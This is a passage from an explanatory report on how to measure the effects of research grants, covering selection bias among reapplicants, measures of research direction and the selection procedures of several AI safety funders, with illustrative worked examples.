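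Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who were funded and 15% of those who were turned down later won a grant meant for more senior researchers. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and only 2 or 3 points could be an effect of the early grant.

The paper reports a "p" of 0.087 for this smaller gap, but this is a Bayesian posterior probability rather than an ordinary p-value. It means that, under the model, there is about a 9% chance that the true difference runs the other way and a 91% chance that the just-funded group had the higher success rate. A conventional two-sided test on the same numbers would give a p-value of about 0.17 and a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 6 points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it is almost certainly far below the 16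 points that Bol and colleagues found.

Results also differed by funder. In Luxembourg, 46% of funded applicants near the funding cutoff won later funding, compared with 14% of unfunded ones. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, unfunded applicants were more likely to win later funding (50%, compared with 38% of funded ones). Traag and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the bridge grants this agency offers to highly ranked applicants who miss out. However, they tracked applicants only within each funder, so someone who was turned down in Vienna and then won a European grant counts as unfunded.

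A second analysis used all the applications and a statistical model that inferred each applicant's unobserved quality from citations and review scores. It estimated that 36% of funded applicants of average quality applied again within five years, compared with 29% of similar unfunded applicants. Reviewers didn't give previously funded applicants higher scores. As in the Netherlands, rejected applicants fell behind partly because fewer of them applied again.

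### How a comparison of reapplicants goes wrong

The replication also reproduced the setback result, but only among people who reapplied. Traag and colleagues looked at people near the funding line who applied again five years later, and measured citations to the papers they had published in between. The unfunded group's papers drew 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, and the funded group's drew 3.90 times. When the researchers counted papers by everyone near the line, including people who never reapplied, they found no significant difference.

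A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 just-funded and 100 just-rejected applicants are exactly alike. In each group, 20 people do work that gets 10 times the average citations and 80 do work that gets 5 times the average, so each group averages 6. The grant has no effect on anyone's citations. It does affect who applies again:

| | Strong researchers who reapply | Others who reapply | Average citation rate of reapplicants |
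|---|---|---|---|
| Just-funded | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 6 |
| Just-rejected | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 8 |

Funded people reapply at the same rate whatever their record, but rejected people reapply mostly when their work has gone well since the rejection. An evaluator who studies only reapplicants would therefore conclude that rejection raises citations by a third, when it only changed who reapplied.

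Both the funding decision and a person's success affect whether that person reapplies, so statisticians call reapplying a *collider*. Selecting people by whether they reapplied creates a correlation between the funding decision and success even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

Conservative removal doesn't solve the problem here. To make the groups equal in size, the evaluator deletes the five worst just-funded reapplicants. This leaves 5 strong researchers and 15 others, with an average of 6.25, compared with 8 for the just-rejected group. The procedure fails because strong researchers are more likely to reapply after being rejected than after being funded. If 12 strong and 13 other just-funded researchers had reapplied, deleting five of the others would leave 12 strong researchers and 8 others, and both groups would average 8.

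The disagreement depends on whether rejection ever makes a good researcher more likely to apply again. Over five years it easily could, since someone with a grant may not need another yet. Wang and colleagues studied ten years, by which time most first grants would have run out, so this explanation is weaker. They also got similar results when they kept everyone who had published at least one paper, a much looser filter. The replication doesn't include the NIH, so it can't show that their finding was an artefact.

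In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag and colleagues found no setback effect, meaning a benefit to applicants from being turned down, at any of the six funders over a ten-year window. A public review of the paper goes further and argues that even the five-year result comes from the Austrian fund alone. A funder would need much better evidence before concluding that turning people down is good for them.

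### Keeping everyone in a study of safety grants

An evaluator of AI safety grants could make the same mistake without noticing, because the share of a person's papers that are on safety is defined only for people who publish. Suppose that five years after a decision, 90 of 100 just-funded applicants still publish, and 60% of their papers are on safety. Only 60 of 100 just-rejected applicants still publish, but they are the most committed, and 70% of their papers are on safety. Among people who still publish, grants appear to have lowered the safety share by 10 percentage points. If applicants who no longer publish are counted as zero, the average is 54% for the funded group and 42% for the rejected group, and grants raised the share by 12 points.

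Restricting a study to people "still in the field" would bias the comparison, because keeping people in the field is one of the main things a safety grant might do. The study would exclude rejected applicants who left and compare grantees only with those who stayed without the grant.

Recording a zero for people who stop publishing is sometimes wrong, because some will be doing safety work inside a company or a government that keeps it private. It is better to choose an outcome that everybody has, such as the share of working time spent on safety, and collect it from all applicants. If the evaluator can't trace the 10 missing grantees and 40 missing rejected applicants in this example, the effect could be anywhere from −28 points (if the missing grantees do no safety work and the missing rejected applicants do only safety work) to +22 points (if the reverse is true). No statistical adjustment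 can narrow that range without an assumption about why people went missing.

Following up only grantees is a more familiar version of the error. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) notes that funders have review scores for every application but usually have outcomes only for those they funded. It describes a 2018 study that found no link between reviewer disagreement and later citations, but that study covered only 227 funded applications out of 2,063. A proposal with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubtful ones would often have fallen below the funding line, so the most interesting cases were probably missing. A safety fund that tracked only its grantees would have the same gap in its data when deciding whether to back such applicants.

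How a funder treats rejected applicants can also change the measured effect of its grants. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary from the Research on Research Institute, which ran the replication, Vincent Traag urges funders to tell rejected applicants how close they came and encourage the best to try again. This seems like good advice, but more of the applicants who narrowly missed out would then stay in the field and win money later, so the fund's grants would appear to achieve less. A fund that starts doing this partway through a study should analyse the earlier and later rounds separately.

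## Research direction as the outcome

Research direction is harder to measure than publication count. Two evaluators who used different measures could follow the same grantees and disagree about whether those grantees had moved into safety.

### Four measures

Suppose an evaluator sorts all research into topics and writes wₖ for the share of a person's work that goes to topic k over some period. The shares add up to 1, and the full list is the person's research direction in that period. The safety share is the sum of wₖ over the topics that count as safety.

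To apply this definition, evaluators have to decide which topics count as safety, how long the period is, and whether "work" means papers, hours or money. They also need a rule for co-authored papers, since one author may have spent two years on a paper and another an afternoon.

The most direct measure of research direction is the share of papers that are about safety. A rise from 40% to 50% is easy to understand, but someone has to label every paper, and the result depends on those labels.

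A second measure compares the text of a person's papers with the text of the funder's call. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, such as how heavily it uses each of a few hundred groups of related words. It then calculates the *cosine similarity* of two lists P and Q:

S(P, Q) = Σ PₖQₖ / (√ΣPₖ² × √ΣQₖ²)

If none of the numbers are negative, S ranges from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for texts with the same mix. Nobody has to label papers or define safety beyond the call's text. But a grantee who leaves the call's topic for a more important safety problem will appear to have drifted away from safety.

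The third measure is the distance between a person's later and earlier work. The formula is the same, but P and Q are now the person's topic shares before and after the award. Someone who moves from 20% safety and 80% training efficiency to 60% safety and 40% efficiency gets a similarity of 0.74, and so does someone who makes the opposite move, out of safety. Because the measure shows how far people move but not in which direction, a safety funder can't use it alone to judge whether a grant worked.

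Finally, an evaluator can ask whether the person still works on safety at a fixed date after the grant ends. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish somebody who spends a tenth of their time on safety from somebody who works on it full time, but it can be recorded for everyone, including people who don't publish. For grants meant to bring people into the field, this may be the outcome the funder cares about most.

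### Hard cases

Some grantees cause trouble for several of these measures at once:

| Grantee | Safety share of papers | Similarity to the call | Distance from earlier work | Still on safety later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels old work as safety | Rises | Rises | Small, if topics come from citations | Yes |
| Publishes nothing | No value | No value | No value | Known only by asking |
| Joins a company and stops publishing | No value after the move | No value after the move | No value after the move | Known only by asking |
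| Does work that makes AI both safer and more capable | Depends on the labelling rule | Depends on the call's wording | Does not depend on the safety label | Depends on the labelling rule |

A grantee can make existing work look like safety research by changing only the abstracts. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, warns that funders' priorities may end up supporting "already existing research lines under new headings". A lottery would not stop an evaluator from mistaking this relabelling for a change in research direction, because winners have more reason than losers to keep using the funder's vocabulary. To check for relabelling, an evaluator can shuffle papers from before and after the funding decision, hide the author names, dates and acknowledgements, and ask readers to classify each paper by its experiments. If the earlier papers also count as safety research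 under the same rule, the apparent rise in safety research disappears. Grouping papers by what they cite also helps, since a relabelled paper probably still cites the same literature.

The estimated effect can depend heavily on whether work that serves both purposes counts as safety. Suppose just-funded applicants average ten papers each, of which five are clearly safety, one serves both purposes and four are unrelated to safety. Just-rejected applicants also average ten, but two are clearly safety, four serve both purposes and four are unrelated. If only the clearly safety papers count, the safety shares are 50% and 20%, so the grant adds 30 percentage points. If papers that serve both purposes also count, both shares are 60% and the grant adds nothing. In this example, the grant has moved people from mixed work to pure safety work, and the funder has to decide, preferably before seeing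 the data, whether it values that change.

Existing studies mostly avoid the problem of people who stop publishing. In their study of Swedish grants, Mancuso and Broström filled gaps in publication records by copying the nearest year that had a value. This produced about 14% of their yearly values, and it assumes that researchers who stop publishing haven't changed direction. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied British grants. According to the earlier version in Madsen's dissertation, they kept only grantees with at least two papers from before the grant, two from the grant itself and two from afterwards. That left 10,475 of 31,839 grants.

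These choices may do little harm in studies of established university scientists, most of whom keep publishing, but in AI safety they could hide some of the most important outcomes. One grantee might join a company to build monitoring tools full-time and another to make models cheaper to run. If both stopped publishing, their publication records would look the same. If grants help people get jobs at companies, more grantees than rejected applicants will disappear from the publication data.

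An evaluator could include applicants who don't publish by asking every applicant what share of their working time goes to safety. Grantees may exaggerate, so the evaluator can check the answers against blindly classified papers for those who publish and against job descriptions for the rest.

### Papers from the grant and papers after it

A funder that pays for a safety project should expect some safety papers from it. Pooling all the papers since the award mixes this expected output with a separate outcome, which is whether the researcher continues safety work after the funding ends.

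Consider a researcher who writes ten papers in each of three periods:

| Period | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before the award | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Three years of the grant | 6 of 10, all paid for by the grant | 60% |
| Three years after the grant | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Pooling the last two periods gives a safety share of 45%, which is 25 points above the starting level, but the increase that remains after the grant ends is only 10 points.

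Madsen and Nielsen separated the periods for researchers in engineering, physics and bioscience. They compared 900 targeted grants, awarded under priorities set by one of two British research councils, with 9,575 grants for topics that researchers had chosen themselves. They sorted papers into 868 topics according to citation links and calculated the similarity between each person's topic shares in different periods. The figures come from the version in Madsen's dissertation:

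| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Other grants | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 | −0.084 |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.021 |

Papers from targeted grants differed more from the researchers' earlier work, but most of the difference disappeared once the grants ended. The remaining difference was 0.021 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.041). In a second statistical model it was 0.015, with an interval that includes zero. Any lasting effect of targeting on these researchers was therefore very small.

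The similarities are harder to interpret than the gaps because a few papers give a noisy measure of a person's interests. Someone whose interests were always split evenly between two topics would score about 0.73 on average with two papers in each period.

Madsen and Nielsen had no random or quasi-random variation in funding. They matched researchers on earlier publications and citations, career stage, discipline, and the type and size of grant, but couldn't match on what people planned to do next. Everyone in the study had a grant, so comparing targeted grants with other grants can't show what would have happened without funding.

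*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a 2026 study by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), made a similar comparison for grants from Norway's research council and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It found no clear evidence that targeted funding led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than other funding. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' whole output changed gradually and by similar amounts under both kinds of grant. An evaluator who looked only at those papers would have seen a much larger effect on research direction.

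An earlier description of the project, the 2025 conference summary *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* by Brady, Traag and colleagues, sounded more positive. It reported that first results suggested a close alignment between what researchers published and what targeted programmes funded. Both statements can be true, because a programme that picks people who already work on its topic will show close alignment even if it doesn't change what anyone studies. The design used other grants, rather than rejected applicants, as a baseline for how much topics change anyway, so, like the British study, it can't isolate the effect of receiving money.

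RoRI cautions that targeted programmes vary widely in their aims and that the study did not cover results such as patents or contracts. Both points matter for safety funders, whose grantees may produce software, model evaluations or advice to governments.

Separating out the grant's own papers works when everyone has a grant, but it makes the comparison misleading in a cutoff or lottery study, because rejected applicants have no grant papers to remove. If an evaluator dropped the six grant papers of the researcher in the first table, four papers would remain from that period, none of them on safety. The safety share would fall from 20% to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the grant had driven the person out of the field. A safer method is to count everything that both groups publish in the same calendar years. One window can cover the grant, and another can start after most of the grant's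 papers have come out.

### The price of a change of direction

Researchers may return to their old topics because changing topics is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated this cost using targeted NIH funding calls. Each call set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children.

Myers first examined who applied, using about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. In the average pairing, the scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying. Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but the call's closeness to a scientist's past work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

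Myers compared how strongly funding and familiarity attract scientists to a project. He found that they would accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work only for about four times as much expected funding. An example in his appendix shows how small this step is. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against a relative of HIV in them. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) converts the result into dollars and estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants pays.

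These prices measure what it takes to get a scientist to apply, and they may be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency was funding. Scientists may have avoided some of those subjects for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as a low chance of getting a result. If staff set larger budgets for the unpopular subjects, the estimates will understate how much scientists respond to money.

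Moving into AI safety could also cost less than changing direction in biomedicine, where one piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who turns to safety can keep using much of the same software and hardware, although their expertise and reputation may not transfer as easily. Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of this move. The finding about familiarity probably applies to AI safety too, in which case a safety call will mostly attract people who already do safety work or something close to it. These applicants can't change direction as much as the wider population of researchers could, and the funder won't see how researchers whose work is further from safety would have responded.

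Myers then estimated how winning affected applicants. Two NIH proposals of equal quality can have different chances of being funded because one institute has less money than another. Myers used this difference as an instrument, much as an evaluator uses the cutoff in a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. His study therefore has quasi-random variation in who received a targeted grant, which the British study and RoRI's lacked.

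Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. NIH research grants commonly last about that long, so the change of direction may have been mostly the funded project itself. The result agrees with the British finding and is stronger evidence because the losers provide a credible counterfactual. Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff estimates had been too imprecise to show whether NIH grants changed research direction.

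Some programmes may steer researchers more successfully. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) examines grants from the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. After the award, funded scientists' work moved closer to the grant's topic than matched controls' work did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract researchers from other fields, and smaller for general calls.

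This result may encourage a safety fund that wants newcomers, but the study matched funded scientists with controls and had no quasi-random variation. Unless the controls had also applied for the same grants, the comparison mixes the effect of winning with whatever led the funded scientists to apply. An evaluator needs data on both rejected applicants and people who never applied to separate the two.

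### Funded and rejected applicants in Sweden

Mancuso and Broström had data on both groups. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave them the records of 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, with 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. The foundation is independent and publishes two or three targeted calls a year on subjects such as materials for energy or software-intensive systems.

The study measured research direction by scoring how similar the title and abstract of each researcher's papers were to the text of the funding call. It averaged each researcher's scores by year, from five years before the call to five years after. It matched applicants with researchers in Sweden who published in the same subject areas but had not applied. The matching used seniority, gender, publication record and several other characteristics, including how close their work had been to the call in each of the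 five previous years.

Finally, they compared the groups' changes in similarity, the method that gave the 5-point estimate for the invented fund. The 2023 working paper reports the differences in standard deviations of similarity:

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Funded applicants against rejected applicants | −0.016 |

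The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. Rejected applicants moved towards the foundation's topics about as much as funded ones, and both moved more than people who hadn't applied. The published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reaches the same conclusion. The movement was modest. If similarity follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations takes someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile.

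Mancuso and Broström had expected the winners to move further, so they checked whether they had missed an effect. Winners did not publish significantly more than rejected applicants, which is evidence against the possibility that they used the money to hire students and publish more papers of every kind, diluting the on-topic ones. The applicants' movement levelled off from the third year with no sign of a later rise, which suggests that the grant's papers did not appear too late to count. There was some evidence that young winners, especially men, moved less towards the call than comparable rejected applicants, but this came from one of many subgroup comparisons and may well be chance.

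They favor the explanation that applying itself changes researchers. Writing a proposal on a set topic leads them to develop new ideas and meet new collaborators, and those who lose can pursue the ideas with other money. A targeted grant is then somewhat like a prize, which can influence everyone who competes for it as well as the winner. They suggest that a funder who accepts this view might do less to hold grantees to their original plans.

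The evidence that money made no difference is too weak to support that advice. The foundation's panels chose the winners after outside reviewers had read the proposals and the applicants' CVs, and the study used neither a cutoff nor a lottery. Panels may favour well-advanced projects whose leaders are about to move on to something else. If the winners would have moved by only 0.05 without a grant, and the grant moved them by another 0.05, they would end up close to the rejected applicants' 0.116, and the comparison would not reveal the effect of funding. With 152 winning applications, the study could also miss a modest effect by chance. In the 2026 version, Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the effect of a grant from the way panels select winners.

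Myers's study is more convincing on how a grant affects someone who has already applied, because it uses quasi-random variation. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the results may differ because he studied a different funder and field and measured similarity by medical subject headings. But Myers's comparison of winners with losers does not show whether the call had already shifted the research direction of both groups, and only the Swedish study tried to find out.

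### The effect of a call and the effect of a grant

Suppose the invented fund announces a call for safety research, and applicants near the cutoff have 40% of their papers on safety beforehand. Three different histories could follow:

| What happens | Share with no call | Rejected | Funded | Effect of the call | Effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The call moves everyone who applies | 40% | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 0 points |
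| Applicants were already moving | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| The call and the grant each contribute | 45% | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 5 points |

(The effect of the call here means its effect on a rejected applicant.)

A cutoff or lottery study would correctly find no effect of the grant in the first two rows. It could not tell the two rows apart, because everyone it compares has already seen the call and applied. But in the first row, the call itself shifted applicants toward safety. If each of the 100 applicants writes ten papers and the share on safety rises by 10 percentage points, the field gains 100 safety papers, or more than three for each of the 30 grants.

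The fund could not save money by announcing calls and paying nobody, because researchers would stop writing proposals once they learned that no one won. It has to award the 30 grants to get 100 people to apply. A result of zero would still be useful, because it would show that choosing different winners from the same applicants would not have changed how much safety work the applicants did. A fund that got this result might do better to publicize its calls more widely than to put more effort into selection.

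In the second row, the call had no effect because people applied when they were already turning towards safety. For example, an applicant might have begun a safety project in the spring, seen the call in the summer and written the project up as a proposal. In that case, rejected applicants would move towards the topic as quickly as funded ones, as they did in Sweden.

Mancuso and Broström acknowledge this possibility but expect it to matter less for targeted calls, where applicants can't simply submit their current work. They also found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the call. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules it out. Myers found that most people who answer targeted calls already do work that fits the call. Matching on published papers can correct for that fit, but it can't account for projects that applicants have started and not yet published.

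The timing of the movement also suggests that at least part of it would have happened anyway. Most of the Swedish applicants' movement happened within the first three years, and a paper that appears in the year after a call often reports work that began before it. The yearly figures can't show when the movement started, because each is an average over three years, so the figure for the year before a call includes papers from the year of the call itself. The comparison could also understate the call's effect, since some non-applicants may have read the call and changed their plans without applying.

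A funder could measure the effect of its calls for proposals by randomising which topics it announces. Suppose it would be equally happy to support six safety topics but has money for three. It lists the researchers who work near each topic, then draws three topics at random for this year's calls and leaves the others for later. Comparing everyone on the lists for the announced topics with everyone on the other lists shows how the calls changed research direction. The evaluator has to include people who never apply, because the topics left for later have no applicants yet.

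A small effect would be hard to detect with this design. If 50 of the 1,000 researchers near a topic apply and each moves by 10 points, the average for the whole list rises by only half a point. Personal invitations might produce a larger difference. The fund could invite a random half of the list and compare their later work with that of the rest. If it then chose among the fundable proposals by lottery, it could also measure the added effect of the money in the same round.

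## How AI safety funders choose, and which designs their choices allow

An evaluator can use these designs only if a fund selects applicants using a score cutoff or has a group of applicants who could have entered a draw. AI safety funders rarely publish scores, but several have described their procedures in enough detail to tell which design might fit.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, chose its grantees in two stages. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first funding round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those.

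At the first stage, applicants sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and whether the team can deliver. Successful applications had to pass all five, so an evaluator could use the margin on the weakest criterion as a running variable. Suppose reviewers graded each criterion from 1 to 5 and a 3 was a pass. A proposal with four 5s and one 2 would then be one grade below the cutoff.

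A passing grade was probably not enough to reach the shortlist. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it judged expressions of interest "holistically", had set no quota for the shortlist, and planned to send out results about a week after the deadline. Reviewers reading 800 proposals that quickly must have made some fairly arbitrary decisions about borderline proposals. That would help an evaluator, but the reviewers may not have recorded a grade for each criterion. An evaluator would first have to find the grades, then check that the chance of reaching the shortlist jumps at a passing grade.

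Finalists next spent three to four weeks with a *Research Sponsor*, an expert from the institute's side who helped them sharpen their aims, plan and budget. The 41 finalists who got no grant had therefore received part of what the programme offers. Suppose this help alone raises a researcher's later safety share by 3 points, and a grant raises it by another 4:

| Applicants | Gain in safety share |
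|---|---|
| Not shortlisted | 0 points |
| Finalists without a grant | 3 points |
| Finalists with a grant | 7 points |

If the funded and rejected finalists were otherwise alike, comparing them would give 4 points, the correct effect of a grant on people who have already had the help. A fuzzy design at the shortlisting line would badly overstate this effect. If 60% of finalists near that line won grants, the average gain just above it would be 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 9 points, which is more than the 7 points from the help and the grant combined. Evaluators could still report the 5.4 points as the effect of reaching the shortlist.

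The final decision is harder to reconstruct. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and each of the fund's backers could also score them by its own criteria. A selection board then decided. A finalist might therefore have several scores, none of which determined the result alone. If the backers kept separate ranked lists, an evaluator could treat each list as a small competition with its own cutoff, as Lanser and van Dalen did with Dutch juries. But with 101 finalists spread over several lists, only a few would be near each cutoff.

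The finalists would make a better lottery pool. The board could have funded the 50 strongest outright, picked 20 others that it found hard to rank, and drawn ten winners from those. All 20 would have had a sponsor's help, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the award. But grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects could also get computing credits. Companies could receive an investment in exchange for shares, so an evaluator would probably want to keep them separate.

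One round provides few finalists of this kind, and there may not be another. The AI Security Institute first said that applications would reopen in summer 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. By August it said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it still expected to run other academic grant programmes. Without a second round, an evaluator can't pool finalists across years, but fewer of the rejected finalists will have won the same grant later.

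### Two other government programmes

The institute's first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, may have included a lottery. It paid up to £200,000 for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than on making the models themselves safer. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), published before the institute changed its name, said that the institute "may use partial randomisation" to decide which applicants reached an expert panel.

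The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the selection that followed but doesn't mention a draw. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, the panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. It remains unclear whether chance played any part. This would be worth asking, because the applicants who lost such a draw would already form a comparison group.

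A draw for places in front of the panel would have given an imprecise estimate of a grant's effect, because only 20 of the 82 applications that reached the panel won a grant. An evaluator would have to divide the difference in outcomes between the draw's winners and losers by about 0.24, which multiplies the random error by about four. Applicants who needed a draw to reach the panel were presumably weaker than average, and if only one in ten of them won a grant, the error would be multiplied by ten.

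Even without a lottery, the scores used for shortlisting are probably a usable running variable. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) asked reviewers to score applications over eight days and to expect about three hours' work each. With 150 reviewers and 300 applications, each application would get about an hour and a half of reading in total across its reviewers. Small differences in score would then depend a lot on luck. In a UK government trial of another funding process, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 was only 0.4 with three reviewers per application, and reaching 0.7 took nine.

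The final choice probably did not follow a score cutoff. The institute selected projects using the panel's advice and the programme's objectives, and the 20 winners cover subjects from healthcare to telecoms. Staff who want such a range of subjects will sometimes pass over a highly ranked proposal. They also hoped to support groups that the institute had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". Such groups may have few other funders, so a grant could make a large difference to them. But if staff funded them whatever their scores, a fuzzy design would not measure the effect of those grants.

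The institute also runs the Challenge Fund, which judges applications as they arrive. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports over a hundred applications in the first three months. Staff who decide one case at a time don't produce a ranked list, so an evaluator has a cutoff to use only if staff score every application against a fixed standard. A lottery could still work if staff gave each application an 80% chance of a grant as soon as they judged it fundable. About ten of every 50 fundable applicants would lose the lottery, and they would form a comparison group that builds up over the years.

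Anyone who follows up rejected applicants to these programmes has to allow for the institute's other grants. The institute encouraged people rejected by the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund to apply to the Alignment Project. Some of them may have been working on the same idea a year later with the institute's money, and this displacement would shrink the measured effect of the earlier grant.

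### Funds that score against a bar

The Long-Term Future Fund uses donations to make mostly small grants, many to individuals working on AI safety. To show donors what more money would fund, it has published lightly fictionalised descriptions of projects close to its funding bar. One list of nine projects ranges from $6,000 for someone to work at weekends on making parts of language models readable, to $175,000 for three years of a PhD. Two of the nine concern biological risks rather than AI.

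The fund evidently knows who its borderline applicants are, which is most of what a discontinuity study needs. But the projects on the list range from a few weekends' work to three years of doctoral research, and a single local effect would average them together. An evaluator would do better to compare projects of similar size and type, though each comparison would then include fewer projects.

The bar also moves with donations, and the fund has turned down promising applications because it had too little money. If a large donation lowers the bar in June, a project may win funding that a project with a similar score missed in May. An evaluator could use the change in the budget as an instrument, much as Myers used differences between NIH institutes. This would assume that nothing else changed between May and June, which is doubtful if donors give more when AI is in the news, because the news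 might also draw applicants into safety work.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund that covers only AI risk, has the clearest cutoff. According to *Our grantmaking process*, from a preview version of its website, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and that assessment, then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Almost all approved applications then pass legal checks, so a regression discontinuity design would be nearly sharp if the managers follow the threshold.

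Its weakness is that the scores come from a few people who know the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.75 and the first two managers have given a 3 and a 2. The application fails with an average of 2.67 if the third manager gives a 3, but passes with an average of 3 if the third gives a 4. An enthusiastic manager can therefore lift a particular applicant just above the threshold, and that kind of control ruins a discontinuity design. Managers also see the first assessment before they score, so the three scores are less independent than they appear.

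The vague threshold suggests a remedy. The fund could let the managers finish scoring and only then draw the threshold at random from between 2.5 and 3. An application with an average score s in that range would have a known chance of funding:

chance = (s − 2.5) ÷ 0.5

For scores between 2.5 and 3, the chance of funding would rise with the score, from 20% at 2.6 to 80% at 2.9. Applications above 3 would still win, and those below 2.5 would still lose. The fund would need to draw a new random number for each application, because using one number for the whole round would just create another cutoff. An evaluator could then weight winners and losers by their chances of funding, as in a lottery with several draws. Managers could still raise a favourite's chances, but they couldn't choose which of two applicants with the same score got the money.

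### An algorithm that sets amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides how much to give each applicant, rather than making a yes-or-no decision. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators advised the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Each evaluator stated how valuable the next dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding, and Tallinn stated how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the results. The published amounts range from $15,950 to just over $2 million.

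A simplified version with one evaluator shows how this affects a discontinuity design. The evaluator assigns a value to the first dollar each organisation would receive, and the value of the next dollar falls by 1 for every $100,000 granted. Each dollar goes to the organisation where it is worth most, and the money runs out when no organisation's next dollar is worth more than 5. An organisation that started at 6 gets $100,000, one that started at 5.1 gets $10,000, and one that started at 4.9 gets nothing.

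Funding is flat below the cutoff at 5 and rises steadily above it. Crossing the cutoff brings almost no money, so outcomes should not jump there, but their slope may change. A *regression kink design* estimates the effect per dollar by dividing the change in the slope of the outcome by the change in the slope of funding. Slopes are much harder to estimate than levels, and the fund published fewer than 90 recommendations in 2025, so it is probably too small for this method.

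Other features make the effect of a grant even harder to measure. Many organisations had already received Speculation Grants, which the fund pays before the main round is over. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety had about $434,000 from these, although its recommended grant in the main round was only $289,000. Some of the money was pledged to match other donations, so the amount an organisation gets depends on its own fundraising. Nearly all the money is general support for organisations, whose research direction can change because people join or leave, even if nobody changes topic.

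The evaluators' disagreements are more promising. The fund divided them into a main group and two specialised groups. One specialised group recommended about $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the main group recommended $46,000 and the other specialised group recommended nothing. If the fund assigned evaluators to applicants at random, much of the variation in grants would also be random, and a researcher could use the assignment as an instrument for funding. The fund would have to change its process first, because in 2025 many applications were open to all three groups.

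### A company-backed fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, reports in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 projects were chosen from over 100 proposals through a "rigorous review process" and received more than $5 million in total. The announcement gives no scores, ranking or cutoff, so outsiders cannot identify a cutoff for a regression discontinuity design or a pool of applicants for a lottery design.

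Better records might not help much, because the proposals answered separate calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, with fewer than three grants per topic on average. The organisation that originally ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An evaluator would need to find out whether the reviewers' scores for the rejected proposals still exist.

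Three of the 11 grantees also appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2025: FAR.AI with $919,000, SecureBio with $754,000 and the University of Toronto with $101,000 for one of its research groups. Established safety organisations seem to draw on several of the same funders. For them, losing one grant may mean a smaller budget or a few months' delay, so comparing them with rejected applicants would probably show a small effect. Individuals applying for a first grant probably have fewer alternatives.

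### Fellowships and the 17-programme audit

Many funders pay for people to enter the field through *fellowships* and courses. A fellowship usually gives a newcomer a few months of training, a mentor and often a stipend. It might mainly affect whether that person works in AI safety at all, whereas a research grant, which pays someone to carry out a project, might mainly affect what they study. Evaluators can use the same designs for both, but they can infer little about one from a result for the other.

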